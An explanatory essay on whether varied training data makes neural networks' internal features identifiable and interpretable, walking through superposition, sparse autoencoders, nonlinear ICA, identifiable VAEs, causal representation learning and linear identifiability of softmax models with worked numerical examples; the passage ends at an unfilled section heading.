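# Does diverse training data make a neural network's internal features more identifiable and interpretable?

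## What it means for a feature to be identifiable, interpretable or learned from diverse data

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through layers of arithmetic. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the unlabelled numbers in the intermediate layers represent. Some suspect that the training data strongly affects how easy this is. They think a network trained on varied enough data cannot rely on memorised shortcuts, so it has to learn real regularities, which people can recognise. Similarly, statistical theorems on *identifiability* give conditions under which a learner can recover the hidden variables behind its data, and a common condition is that the data vary in the right ways.

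If both ideas hold, and "variety" means the same thing in both, then the most broadly trained AI systems should become the easiest to inspect. That would be welcome because a model's text doesn't always show its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's recent models is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. But "variety" may not mean the same thing in both ideas, and a person may not be able to interpret a variable recovered in the theorems' sense.

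### Activations, neurons and features

In a simple video game, the player might run to the right, climb walls, dodge enemies and collect a coin. For each screen, the program sets a few quantities (the coin's height, the wall's height, the enemy's distance) and draws a picture from them. These quantities are *latent factors*, hidden variables that help generate the data. A network that plays the game receives only the pixels.

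Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for each picture, its *activations*, with one number per unit. For example, the third unit's activation might be 0 on most screens and 4.2 on a screen with a coin. A *neuron* is a single unit, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word for layers where the architecture makes the individual units special. It typically does this by applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a layer without such a function, one could multiply the list by an invertible matrix and reverse this in the next layer's weights, and the network would produce the same outputs with completely different units.

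A *feature* is a direction, unit or subspace in the activations that responds to some property of the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Sometimes one neuron is enough, as in the image classifier InceptionV1, which has neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. In the game, 0.6 times neuron 3 plus 0.8 times neuron 7 might track coins even though neither neuron does so alone. To test for such a direction, a researcher can take ten thousand screens on which the coin's height is known and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts it. This is a *linear probe*, and if it succeeds, the activations contain the information in a simple form.

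Many neurons can't be summed up in a single description. Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they call such neurons *polysemantic*. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network with five input features and only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The overlap seldom causes an error because two features are seldom active together, and the ReLU filters out some of the noise.

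A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second model trained to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation list as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. In the pentagon case, a successful SAE would return five directions from two dimensions. Researchers now dispute whether language models need such unpacking. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition, such as the cat-and-car neuron.

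Part of that dispute comes from how researchers measure readability. A feature is *interpretable* if a person can describe it in a way that predicts when it is active and what it does, and studies test different halves of this definition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, test among other things whether a short description predicts when a neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what a neuron adds to the output. One of their neurons fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron has a single effect on the output, which is to promote the word "John". When they measured neurons by output, they found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases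 they sampled.

### Identifiability as a statement about an equivalence class

A quantity is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, though they almost never determine it completely. For example, no set of screenshots could determine whether a network should measure the coin's height in pixels or in tiles, or whether it should represent coins in its first unit or its second. The solutions that the data and assumptions can't distinguish form an *equivalence class*, and a claim of identifiability is incomplete unless it specifies that class.

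*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of identifiability. An unknown map g turns latent factors z into an observation x = g(z), and an encoder network f turns x into a code. The function h = f∘g therefore maps the true factors to the code, and f identifies the factors up to a class of functions G if h belongs to G. The smaller G is, the stronger the result. The paper's example is an electrical circuit with four factors: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

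| Result | Form of the code h(z) | Code for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing definite | Any invertible remixing, however curved | Any tangle of the four |
| Linear identifiability | Az + b, with A an invertible matrix | Every unit a weighted sum of T, R, I and V |
| One factor per unit, on a warped scale | An invertible curve applied to each factor separately, in any order | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) |
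| Axis alignment | Reordering and rescaling only | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) |

The bottom row is the strongest. The two middle rows can't be ranked against each other, because linear identifiability permits mixing but no warping, while the row below it permits warping but no mixing.

A learner without further assumptions ends up in the top row. Suppose one network compresses pictures into a code and a second rebuilds the pictures from it. If we insert any invertible function after the first network and its inverse before the second, the rebuilt pictures and the training score stay the same, but the code may become unrecognizable. Ruling out these scrambled codes requires something besides the score, and many theorems use variation in the data.

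Identifiability also depends on what the code is compared with. *Position* (2025), a paper on self-supervised learning, calls identifiability *absolute* when it relates the code to the true factors and *relative* when it relates two trained models to each other. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) uses the relative kind and treats two models as equivalent if an invertible matrix maps the representations of one to those of the other. Two models could be equivalent in this sense even if neither recovers the true factors.

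### Why a probe can succeed while every neuron stays mixed

Linear identifiability does not guarantee that individual neurons are interpretable. Let c be the coin's height and e the enemy's distance, and suppose that a layer of two neurons computes c + e and c − e. Half the sum of the neurons is c and half their difference is e, so a linear probe can recover both exactly. If c = 3 and e = 1, for example, the neurons output 4 and 2, and the probe returns 3 and 1. But each neuron, examined on its own, responds to both the coin and the enemy.

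The usual scores give different results here. R², the share of the factors' variance that the probe explains, is a perfect 1. The mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each neuron with one factor and averages the strength of the correlations, is about 0.71 if c and e are independent and have equal variance. Joshi and colleagues point out that R² cannot distinguish a mixed code from an axis-aligned one. But in their tests, when the factors themselves were correlated, the mean correlation coefficient rose as high as 0.97 for codes that still mixed the factors. In a game where enemies tend to guard coins, a high correlation score would therefore be weak evidence that each neuron encodes a single factor.

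Ordinary training gives no reason to expect each neuron to represent a single factor. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study a network that learns to predict labels from observations, where the log-odds of the labels are linear in the latent factors. Their result depends on the *effective latent dimension*, the number of independent directions in factor space that affect the labels. If the labels depend only on c + e, that number is 1, and no amount of training on them will separate coins from enemies. They prove that if the network has at least as many neurons as the effective dimension, the part of the code that the classifier uses is linear in the factors at every optimum. But any invertible mixture is equally optimal, so single neurons will almost certainly respond to combinations of factors.

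Additional constraints produce axis alignment. The factors must be positive and usually small, and there must be exactly as many neurons as factors. Activations cannot be negative, each neuron's spread is fixed, and the code with the smallest activations is chosen from among the optimal codes. The ban on negative activations rules out a neuron that encodes c − e, which is negative whenever e exceeds c. It allows sums such as c + e, but a sum of independent positive quantities has a higher average than a single one with the same spread, so choosing the smallest activations rules out sums too.

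Responding to a mixture of factors can also be a sensible way for a neuron to help solve a task. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* considers a small ReLU network that has to multiply x by y. A natural method is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. The neurons then respond to x + y and x − y, so they look polysemantic to someone who varies x and y separately. But there is no superposition, because there are only two factors and two dimensions. One could equally say that x + y and x − y are the natural features for this task, and that the observer started with the wrong ones.

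### Pinned down, but not necessarily readable

The data can determine a factor even if an observer doesn't know a name for it. A comment beneath the same essay imagines a researcher with a weak grasp of thermodynamics who examines a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when the system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher mistakenly dismisses it as polysemantic. Olah and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with neurons that detect fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. The neurons puzzled them at first, but turned out to detect a simple cue for the edges of objects against a blurred background.

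The circuit shows that even the list of factors is partly a choice. By Ohm's law, voltage is the product of current and resistance, and resistance depends on temperature, so the four factors have only two degrees of freedom. A code with all four factors and a code with just temperature and current are both correct. Which one suits a person better depends on what they want to do.

Conversely, a feature can be easy to name even though the data do not single it out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs have this problem, because several different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and a readable entry may appear in only one of them. They also cite work in which automated interpretability scores were high even for random structure.

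They propose stating interpretability claims the way statisticians state causal ones. A claim should name its *estimand* (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the interventions needed to measure it, and the equivalence class of explanations that the evidence leaves open. For example, if a probe can predict from a chatbot's activations whether it will refuse a harmful request, that establishes a correlation. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate, that establishes an effect. Neither result establishes that a different activation would have made the chatbot refuse a particular prompt it complied with. That is a counterfactual claim, which requires further assumptions about what else stays the same. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence allowed. They graded claims largely by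 verbs such as "encodes", so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false results.

How much identifiability is enough depends on the purpose. According to the position paper, telling two classes of input apart requires only linear identifiability, steering a model requires identifying the subspace that belongs to a concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements. Some researchers reply that none of this matters as long as a method succeeds on a well-chosen practical task. That seems right for exploration, as the position paper acknowledges. But success on a task is much less reassuring when the method has to work on inputs unlike those it was tested on, and the paper cites SAE-based probes that failed when the data changed.

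### Three senses of diversity

"Diverse data" can mean at least three things, and the game shows how far apart they are.

*Sample coverage* is the number of distinct examples from one source. A network trained on 100,000 levels from one game's level generator has more sample coverage than one trained on 100. *Breadth* is the range of content, domains or tasks, and it grows when the designer adds racing games, puzzles, new artwork or written instructions.

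The third sense, the *spanning condition*, comes from the theorems. It concerns *environments*, settings in which the factors follow different distributions while the rule that draws the picture stays the same. (An observed label or time stamp that shifts the factors' distribution, called an *auxiliary variable*, can serve the same purpose.) Suppose that three versions of the game each raise the average of one factor, the first for coins, the second for walls and the third for distance to enemies. The changes to the three factors are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are three independent directions. If the changes were instead (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3), all three versions would shift the factors in the same direction and wouldn't help a learner tell them apart. The exact requirement differs from theorem to theorem, and shifts in averages are only the simplest case.

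A million levels in which every enemy stands beside a coin give huge sample coverage but may leave coin and enemy inseparable. A handful of well-chosen variants of one game could satisfy the spanning condition with almost no breadth, and breadth does not guarantee that the condition is met. As an example from language, the position paper describes a method that learns from pairs of texts in which some concepts have changed. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method will recover something that corresponds to neither one separately, however many pairs there are.

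There are three main positions on whether diversity helps. Identifiability theorists hold that variation of the spanning kind can determine the latent factors up to a named equivalence class, but that identifying single readable units usually takes further assumptions. Proponents of the *diversity hypothesis* make the empirical claim that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. *Understanding RL Vision* proposed this in 2020 after a study of an agent playing the video game CoinRun, and called it "highly unproven". Sceptics doubt that more varied data, or the larger models that usually accompany them, make networks easier to read. They can cite Cammarata, who reports that changing an image model's architecture, with the same training data, raised the share of readable neurons in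 its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. They can also cite *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), in which the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many neurons per token, or word fragment, as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.

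## Why data from several environments can reveal hidden factors

Under the theorists' assumptions, data from a single environment provably cannot determine the latent factors, no matter how many examples there are or how well they cover that environment. Later theorems showing that the factors can be determined all add something to the data, most often further environments. The theorems that add environments specify how those environments must differ.

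### One environment is not enough

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) is the task of recovering independent factors from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. The task is usually solvable if each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) describe in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, the exception is when the factors are Gaussian, meaning their values follow a bell curve. Rotating Gaussian factors produces new ones that fit the data equally well.

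A game mixes its factors in a far more complicated way when it draws a screen. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that if the mixing can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions, some of them absurd. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, we can replace x₂ on each screen with its percentile among all screens that have the same x₁. This percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. A learner that looks only for independent components could therefore conclude that the brightness of the first pixel is a latent factor.

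*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a related result about *disentangled* representations, in which a change to one factor changes only one entry of the code. For any two or more independent factors, the paper constructs a function that mixes every factor into every entry but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Suppose the coin's height and the enemy's distance are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The function converts each to a Gaussian scale, rotates the pair, and converts back. With a rotation of 30 degrees, a screen with factors (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0, 1) on the Gaussian scale, then (−0.50, 0.87) after the rotation, and finally (0.31, 0.81). Raising only the coin's height to 0.84 changes both entries, giving (0.64, 0.91).

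But the scrambled factors are also independent and uniform, because rotating two independent Gaussians of equal variance gives two independent Gaussians with that same variance. A program that unscrambled these factors and then drew the picture would produce the same screens with the same frequencies as the original program. Any code a learner settles on must therefore be entangled with respect to the factors of at least one of the two programs.

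Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the tuning seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors. The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it covers arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right solution. So a network trained on one source won't necessarily mix the factors together, but its training data may contain nothing to prevent this.

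### What a second environment adds

The simplest case is two Gaussian sources, s₁ and s₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixing rotates them by 30 degrees:

x₁ = 0.87 s₁ − 0.50 s₂

x₂ = 0.50 s₁ + 0.87 s₂

The covariance matrix of the observations has the variances of x₁ and x₂ on its diagonal and their covariance elsewhere. Here it is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). A rotation by 10 degrees or 75 degrees would give the same matrix. Because the covariance matrix fully determines a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, we cannot tell from the data which rotation produced them.

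Suppose that in a second environment s₁ has variance 4, while s₂ and the rotation stay the same. The variance of x₁ is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25, the variance of x₂ is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75, and their covariance is 0.433 × (4 − 1) = 1.30. The covariance matrix has rows (3.25, 1.30) and (1.30, 1.75). Its eigenvectors, the directions in which the cloud is longest and shortest, are (0.87, 0.50) and (−0.50, 0.87). The sources s₁ and s₂ entered the mixture along these directions, so the learner can undo the rotation, up to the order and sign of the sources.

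If the second environment had variances 4 and 4 instead, the rows would be (4, 0) and (0, 4). The cloud would be bigger but just as round, so the learner still couldn't find the axes. Adding more environments of this kind wouldn't help. An environment can reveal the axes only if it changes the variances of the two sources by different ratios.

### Time segments as environments

When the mixing is nonlinear, covariance matrices are no longer enough to identify the factors. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) gave the first broadly applicable identifiability proof for this case. It considers a time series x = g(z), where the map g is fixed and the factors are independent, but each factor's distribution differs from one time segment to the next. In the simplest version, the log density of factor i in segment τ is λᵢ(τ)q(zᵢ)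 minus a normalising constant. For a Gaussian factor whose variance changes, q(z) is −z²/2 and λ is 1 divided by the variance.

*Time-contrastive learning* trains a network to predict which segment each observation came from, without using the factors themselves as training data. The prediction comes from a linear classifier on top of the last hidden layer, h(x). The proof that this layer recovers the factors has four steps.

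1. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier's score for segment τ equals the log density of x in that segment minus its log density in segment 1, up to a constant.
2. Each of these log densities is the log density of the factors plus a term for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around x. Since g is the same in both segments, the stretching term cancels.
3. What remains is one linear equation per segment. Together they say that W h(x) = L q(z) + a constant, where W holds the classifier's weights and L has the entry λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1) for each segment τ and factor i.
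4. If the columns of L are linearly independent, one can solve for q(z). The result is q(z) = A h(x) + d, where A is an invertible matrix.

The theorems require a fixed map from factors to observations because the second step depends on it. If each segment also had its own artwork, the stretching terms would differ between segments and the subtraction would not cancel them.

The matrix L meets the spanning condition if, for example, the two sources have variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (4, 4) in three segments. The corresponding values of λ are (1, 1), (0.25, 1) and (0.25, 0.25), so the differences from the first segment are (−0.75, 0) and (−0.75, −0.75). These are linearly independent, so the theorem applies. The segment with variances (4, 4) supplies the second direction, although it was useless when paired with (1, 1) alone. With variances (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9), both differences would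 be multiples of (1, 1), so L would fail the condition, and adding more segments in which the two sources have equal variances would not help.

The theorem recovers q(z) only up to a linear map. Hyvärinen and Morioka undo this map by running ordinary linear ICA on the hidden layer, which works because the q(zᵢ) are independent and cannot be Gaussian. If q is the squaring function, this still gives only the size of each factor, not its sign. The sign can be recovered in principle, because g is invertible and the surface where zᵢ = 0 divides the observations in two, but Hyvärinen and Morioka concede that this may be very hard in practice.

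### Labels, history and other auxiliary variables

This argument does not depend on time. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) replaces the segment number with any auxiliary variable u, such as a class label, the previous frame of a video or the sound that accompanies it. The factors must be independent of one another once u is known. The learner learns to tell real pairs (x, u) from fake pairs made by shuffling the values of u. Its score is a sum of terms, each depending on u and a single hidden unit.

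The central condition is the *Assumption of Variability*. For each value of u, the slope and curvature of every factor's log density at a given point form a list of 2n numbers, where n is the number of factors. There must be 2n + 1 values of u for which the differences between the first list and the other 2n are linearly independent. If so, and if the hidden layer is an invertible function of the input, each hidden unit ends up as an invertible, possibly nonlinear function of exactly one factor, with no linear mixing.

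The number 2n comes from the proof. The learned score is a sum of single-unit terms, so if we differentiate it with respect to one unit and then a different one, the result is zero. The true log densities must give the same answer. When we differentiate them in the same way, each factor contributes two unknowns:

- the product of the factor's sensitivities to the two units, multiplied by the curvature of its log density
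- the factor's cross-derivative with respect to the two units, multiplied by the slope

Subtracting the equation for one value of u from the others removes a leftover term that doesn't depend on u. That leaves 2n independent equations in 2n unknowns, with zero on the right-hand side, so every unknown is zero. If a factor's sensitivities to each pair of units multiply to zero, the factor can depend on only one unit.

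Hyvärinen and colleagues say this is the only assumption that is not weak or natural. It cannot hold if u changes only one parameter of each factor, such as its variance, because the lists then span at most n dimensions. For such cases they prove a weaker theorem. It requires n + 1 values of u and, like time-contrastive learning, leaves a linear map undetermined.

They also show why a learner usually can't create environments by sorting its own data. The auxiliary variable u has to carry information that isn't already in x. Suppose one observation is x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and we use x₁ itself as u. Once u is known, z₁ = u − z₂, so the factors are no longer independent and the theorem doesn't apply. Dividing screenshots by the brightness of a pixel would cause the same problem.

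### The identifiable variational autoencoder

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is a pair of networks, one that compresses data into a code and one that rebuilds the data from it. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data. An ordinary VAE assumes that the code follows one fixed distribution. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that no model of this kind is identifiable, whatever the fixed distribution is. The paper's *identifiable VAE* lets the distribution depend on an observed variable u.

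In their model, x is g(z) plus noise, and the number of factors, n, may be smaller than the number of observed dimensions. Given u, the factors are independent, and k parameters that depend on u control the distribution of each one. For a Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both change, k = 2. The theorem requires nk + 1 values of u for which a square matrix L is invertible. One of these values is the reference, and each column of L is the list of all nk parameters at one of the other values minus the list at the reference.

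The proof starts with two models that fit the data equally well for every u. If their observations have the same distribution with noise, they also have the same distribution without it, because the noise can be divided out after a Fourier transform. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for the first value of u from the rest removes every term that depends on x alone, including the earlier stretching term. Multiplying by the inverse of L's transpose then gives T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c, where z and z̃ are the two models' factors, and T and T̃ are the functions of them that the changing parameters act on, such as zᵢ and zᵢ² for a Gaussian. The last step is to show that A is invertible.

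The basic guarantee is therefore recovery of these functions up to a linear map A. When k is at least 2, mild smoothness conditions restrict A further, so that each learned variable depends on only one factor. The same is true for k = 1 if the function isn't monotonic, as with zᵢ². But if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, they can be recovered only up to a linear map. The three game versions that each raise one average are an example of this if their factors are Gaussian. Adding a baseline version makes L invertible, but one could still rotate all the factors, rotate their averages to match, and produce identical screens.

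Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five sources and 40 time segments of 1,000 observations each. The identifiable VAE reached a mean correlation coefficient above 0.95 with the true sources, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement all failed. A second experiment shows that large differences between environments can make time-contrastive learning fail. The researchers shifted the mean of one variable so much between segments that this variable alone was enough to identify the segment. The classifier in time-contrastive learning then achieved high accuracy without unmixing the sources, although unlimited data would in theory have forced it to unmix them. The identifiable VAE avoided this failure because it has to model the whole distribution of the data, not just identify the segment.

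The published version of the paper also claimed that the theorem held for discrete observations. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, though their experiments suggest that something like it is true. This matters for language models, since words are discrete.

Class labels can serve as u even when the aim is ordinary prediction. In *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) consider a hospital that wants to classify diseases from X-rays using visible features such as the shape of the heart. They note that a VAE trained simply to predict the disease can do so optimally even if its code is an arbitrary linear mixture of those features. When they add a second objective that uses the label as an input, the model recovers the features up to order and scale, provided that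 their distributions differ enough between diseases. The guarantee doesn't cover features that don't vary with the disease, such as the type of scanner.

### Recovering only the concepts of interest

If both the mean and the variance of each factor change, the identifiable VAE requires 2n + 1 environments for n factors. A realistic image or text might have a thousand factors, which would require about 2,000 environments that differ in the right ways. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) needs fewer environments because it does not try to recover most of the factors.

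They define a concept as a direction a in the latent space, and its value for an input as the weighted sum ⟨a, z⟩. An environment is a version of a baseline dataset filtered with some Gaussian noise, for example to keep only the screens on which the coin is at a certain height. Recovering n concepts requires the baseline and at least n + 1 filtered datasets, so at least n + 2 in total, however many other factors there are. In their example, five concepts in a latent space of 1,000 dimensions require 7 datasets instead of roughly 1,000. The guarantee is strong, because it determines each concept's value up to order, scale and a constant shift.

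For two concepts, four datasets can be enough: all screens, screens with the coin near height 2, screens with the enemy near distance 5, and screens with the coin near height 3 and the enemy near distance 4. The values in the last filter have to differ from those in the single filters. If it used 2 and 5 again, it would repeat information the learner already had, and the condition would fail. The proof for the identifiable VAE would require five datasets for the same problem. Four can be enough here because every filter is assumed to have the same amount of noise, which leaves the learner fewer unknowns to solve for.

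In simulations with two to four concepts and three to eight latent dimensions, a linear map from the learned values explained 94–99% of the variance in the true ones, and the mean correlation coefficients were between 0.86 and 0.98. Rajendran and colleagues then turn to language models, whose training text they consider diverse enough to essentially meet the conditions. On that basis, they build a method for steering a model towards truthful answers. It raised accuracy on a truthfulness test from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best existing method they tested. This is at most weak evidence for the theorem, because the method assumes the model has already recovered the concept, and it doesn't involve counting the environments in the training data.

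### When the factors influence one another

Most of the theorems so far treat the factors as independent within each environment. In a real game, the level generator might place coins on top of walls, so the wall's height w partly determines the coin's height c. *Causal representation learning* is the problem of recovering both the factors and the causal links between them. A *hard* intervention cuts a factor off from its causes, as when coins start to appear at random heights. A *soft* intervention only changes how the factor depends on its causes, as when coins follow the height of the wall less closely than before.

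Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) proved in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* that soft interventions leave an ambiguity that no number of environments can remove. Suppose that in environment k the coin's height is c = aₖw + noise, where w is the wall's height and aₖ is 0.9 in one environment, 0.5 in another and so on. Let c′ = c − w, the height of the coin above the wall. Then c′ = (aₖ − 1)w + noise, which has the same form and the same arrow from wall to coin, so we cannot distinguish c from c′ using the screens. A hard intervention would distinguish them, because it makes c independent of w while c′ still depends on w.

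In general, a factor can stay mixed with one of its causes if that cause, called a *surrounding parent*, also directly influences everything the factor influences. The ambiguity may be harmless here, since a person can understand the coin's height above the ground or above the wall equally well. But c − 0.37w, a quantity people have no name for, would also fit the data.

Jin and Syrgkanis also found that a learner can need fewer environments when each one changes many causal rules instead of just one. If the causal rules and the mixing are linear and the noise is suitably non-Gaussian, n environments are enough for n factors, as long as the rules differ generically between environments. If each environment makes a soft change to only one factor, the learner may need on the order of n² environments, because each one is informative about only that factor. In simulations with 5 to 10 factors,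 their algorithm recovered the whole causal graph about 80% of the time.

Hard interventions give a cleaner result. Jin and Syrgkanis report that von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) achieved full recovery with two paired hard interventions on each factor, even under curved mixing. Pairing is a strong assumption to make about undiscovered factors, because the learner must know which environments target the same factor. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove that this amounts to knowing the targets themselves, up to their order.

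Ng and colleagues' own theorem does not require such knowledge. It allows any smooth, invertible mixing, nonlinear causal rules, and soft changes to several unknown factors at once. Earlier work under equally general conditions could recover which factors were linked but not, in general, the direction of every link. It relied on second derivatives of the log density, which are the same whichever of two factors comes first. Ng and colleagues use third derivatives. If each factor is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, the log density is quadratic in any factor that influences nothing else, so its second derivative with respect to that factor is constant and its third is zero. This shows which factors come last in the causal order. Setting them aside and repeating the procedure on the rest gives the full causal graph, with each factor determined up to a mixture with its surrounding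 parents.

Allowing the factors to depend on each other requires more environments. One of the conditions requires 2n + e + 1 environments, where n is the number of factors and e is the number of pairs that remain dependent once all the other factors are known. Under this condition, three factors in a chain require 9 environments, compared with 7 for three independent factors. A further condition on the third derivatives raises the number again.

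| Setting | Environments for n factors or concepts | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, one parameter of each changes (Khemakhem and colleagues) | n + 1 | A linear map, which extra conditions can often remove |
| Independent factors, mean and variance both change (Khemakhem and colleagues) | 2n + 1 | Order, and a warp of each factor |
| Linear concepts in a larger latent space (Rajendran and colleagues) | n + 2 | Order, scale and shift |
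| Linear causal rules and mixing, all rules change (Jin and Syrgkanis) | n | Order, scale and mixing with surrounding parents |
| The same, one soft change per environment (Jin and Syrgkanis) | On the order of n² in the worst case | The same |
| Paired hard interventions, curved mixing (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | 2n | Order, and a warp of each factor |
| Nonlinear causal rules, curved mixing, unknown soft changes (Ng and colleagues) | At least 2n + e + 1 | Order, warps and mixing with surrounding parents |

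Some researchers are trying to reduce the number of environments required. If scientists can observe the causal variables directly, this number can grow more slowly than the number of variables, because each environment can include interventions on many variables. For example, ten environments allow 1,024 patterns of being changed or left alone, which is enough to give each of 1,000 variables its own pattern. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies the harder case of latent variables and unknown interventions, with few environments and finite samples. Its results are for linear models, and it presents them as a first step towards nonlinear ones, for which every count in the table grows at least in proportion to the number of factors or concepts.

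## How labels and next tokens can play the part of environments

Image classifiers and language models work much like time-contrastive learning, with classes and next tokens, respectively, in place of time segments. This similarity let theorists extend identifiability results to networks that people use in practice. The first such result compares two trained networks with each other. Later results add assumptions about how the data arose, which makes it possible to compare a network with the true factors.

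### Two networks with the same predictions

Suppose a network watches the game and predicts which of three buttons an expert player will press: wait, run or jump. Its last hidden layer turns the screen x into a list of M numbers, f(x). The network also has a list of M output weights, g(y), for each label y. The score of a label is the dot product g(y)·f(x), and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

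p(y | x) = exp(g(y)·f(x)) / Σ exp(g(y′)·f(x)), where the sum runs over all labels y′

Most language models have the same form, with the preceding text as x and the next token as y.

Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives every label the same probability as the first does on every input. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, by Roeder, Metz and Kingma, proves that, under one condition, f′ must equal f multiplied by an invertible matrix. The proof has three steps.

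1. Take two labels, a and b, and divide the probability of a by the probability of b. The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).
2. The second network gives the same ratio, so (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). For a given pair of labels, both sides are linear in the representations.
3. Write down this equation for M pairs of labels, and make the weight differences the columns of two matrices, L′ and L. Together the equations say that L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), and the matrix multiplying f(x) is the same for every input.

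The condition is that L and L′ are invertible, meaning the differences between the labels' weights span all M dimensions. This corresponds to the spanning condition in the environment theorems.

Suppose M is 2 and the first network's weights are (0, 0) for waiting, (1, 0) for running and (0, 1) for jumping. If f(x) = (0.69, 1.10) on some screen, running is twice as likely as waiting and jumping is three times as likely as waiting, so the probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A second network has the weights (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). To give the same probabilities, its two activations must add up to 0.69, and the first minus the second must be 1.10, so they are about (0.90, −0.20). On every screen, its first activation is half the sum of the first network's activations, and its second is half of what remains when the first network's second activation is subtracted from its first. Even if each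 neuron in the first network tracked a single factor, each neuron in the second would respond to both factors.

K labels give at most K − 1 independent weight differences, so a layer with M dimensions needs at least M + 1 labels. With three buttons and a ten-dimensional layer, the differences would span at most a plane, and the probabilities would depend only on the projection of f(x) onto that plane. If two networks made the same predictions, their projections would still match up to a linear map. In the remaining eight dimensions, one network could encode the enemy's distance and the other random noise without changing any probability. Without the spanning condition, then, the result still holds for the part of the representation that affects the predictions.

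Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real networks approach this ideal. They matched directions in two representations and averaged the correlations, which gives a score of 1 if one representation is a linear map of the other. In a simulation with two dimensions and 18 classes, the score rose to 1 as two networks trained from different random starting points. They also trained pairs of networks on small photographs to match the top part of an image to the bottom part. The two networks' representations were more similar when the networks had more training images or wider hidden layers.

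Finally, they compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last hidden layers were more alike than their earlier layers, as expected from a theorem that covers only the last hidden layer. But the four models have different widths and don't make identical predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

### A condition that random weights satisfy

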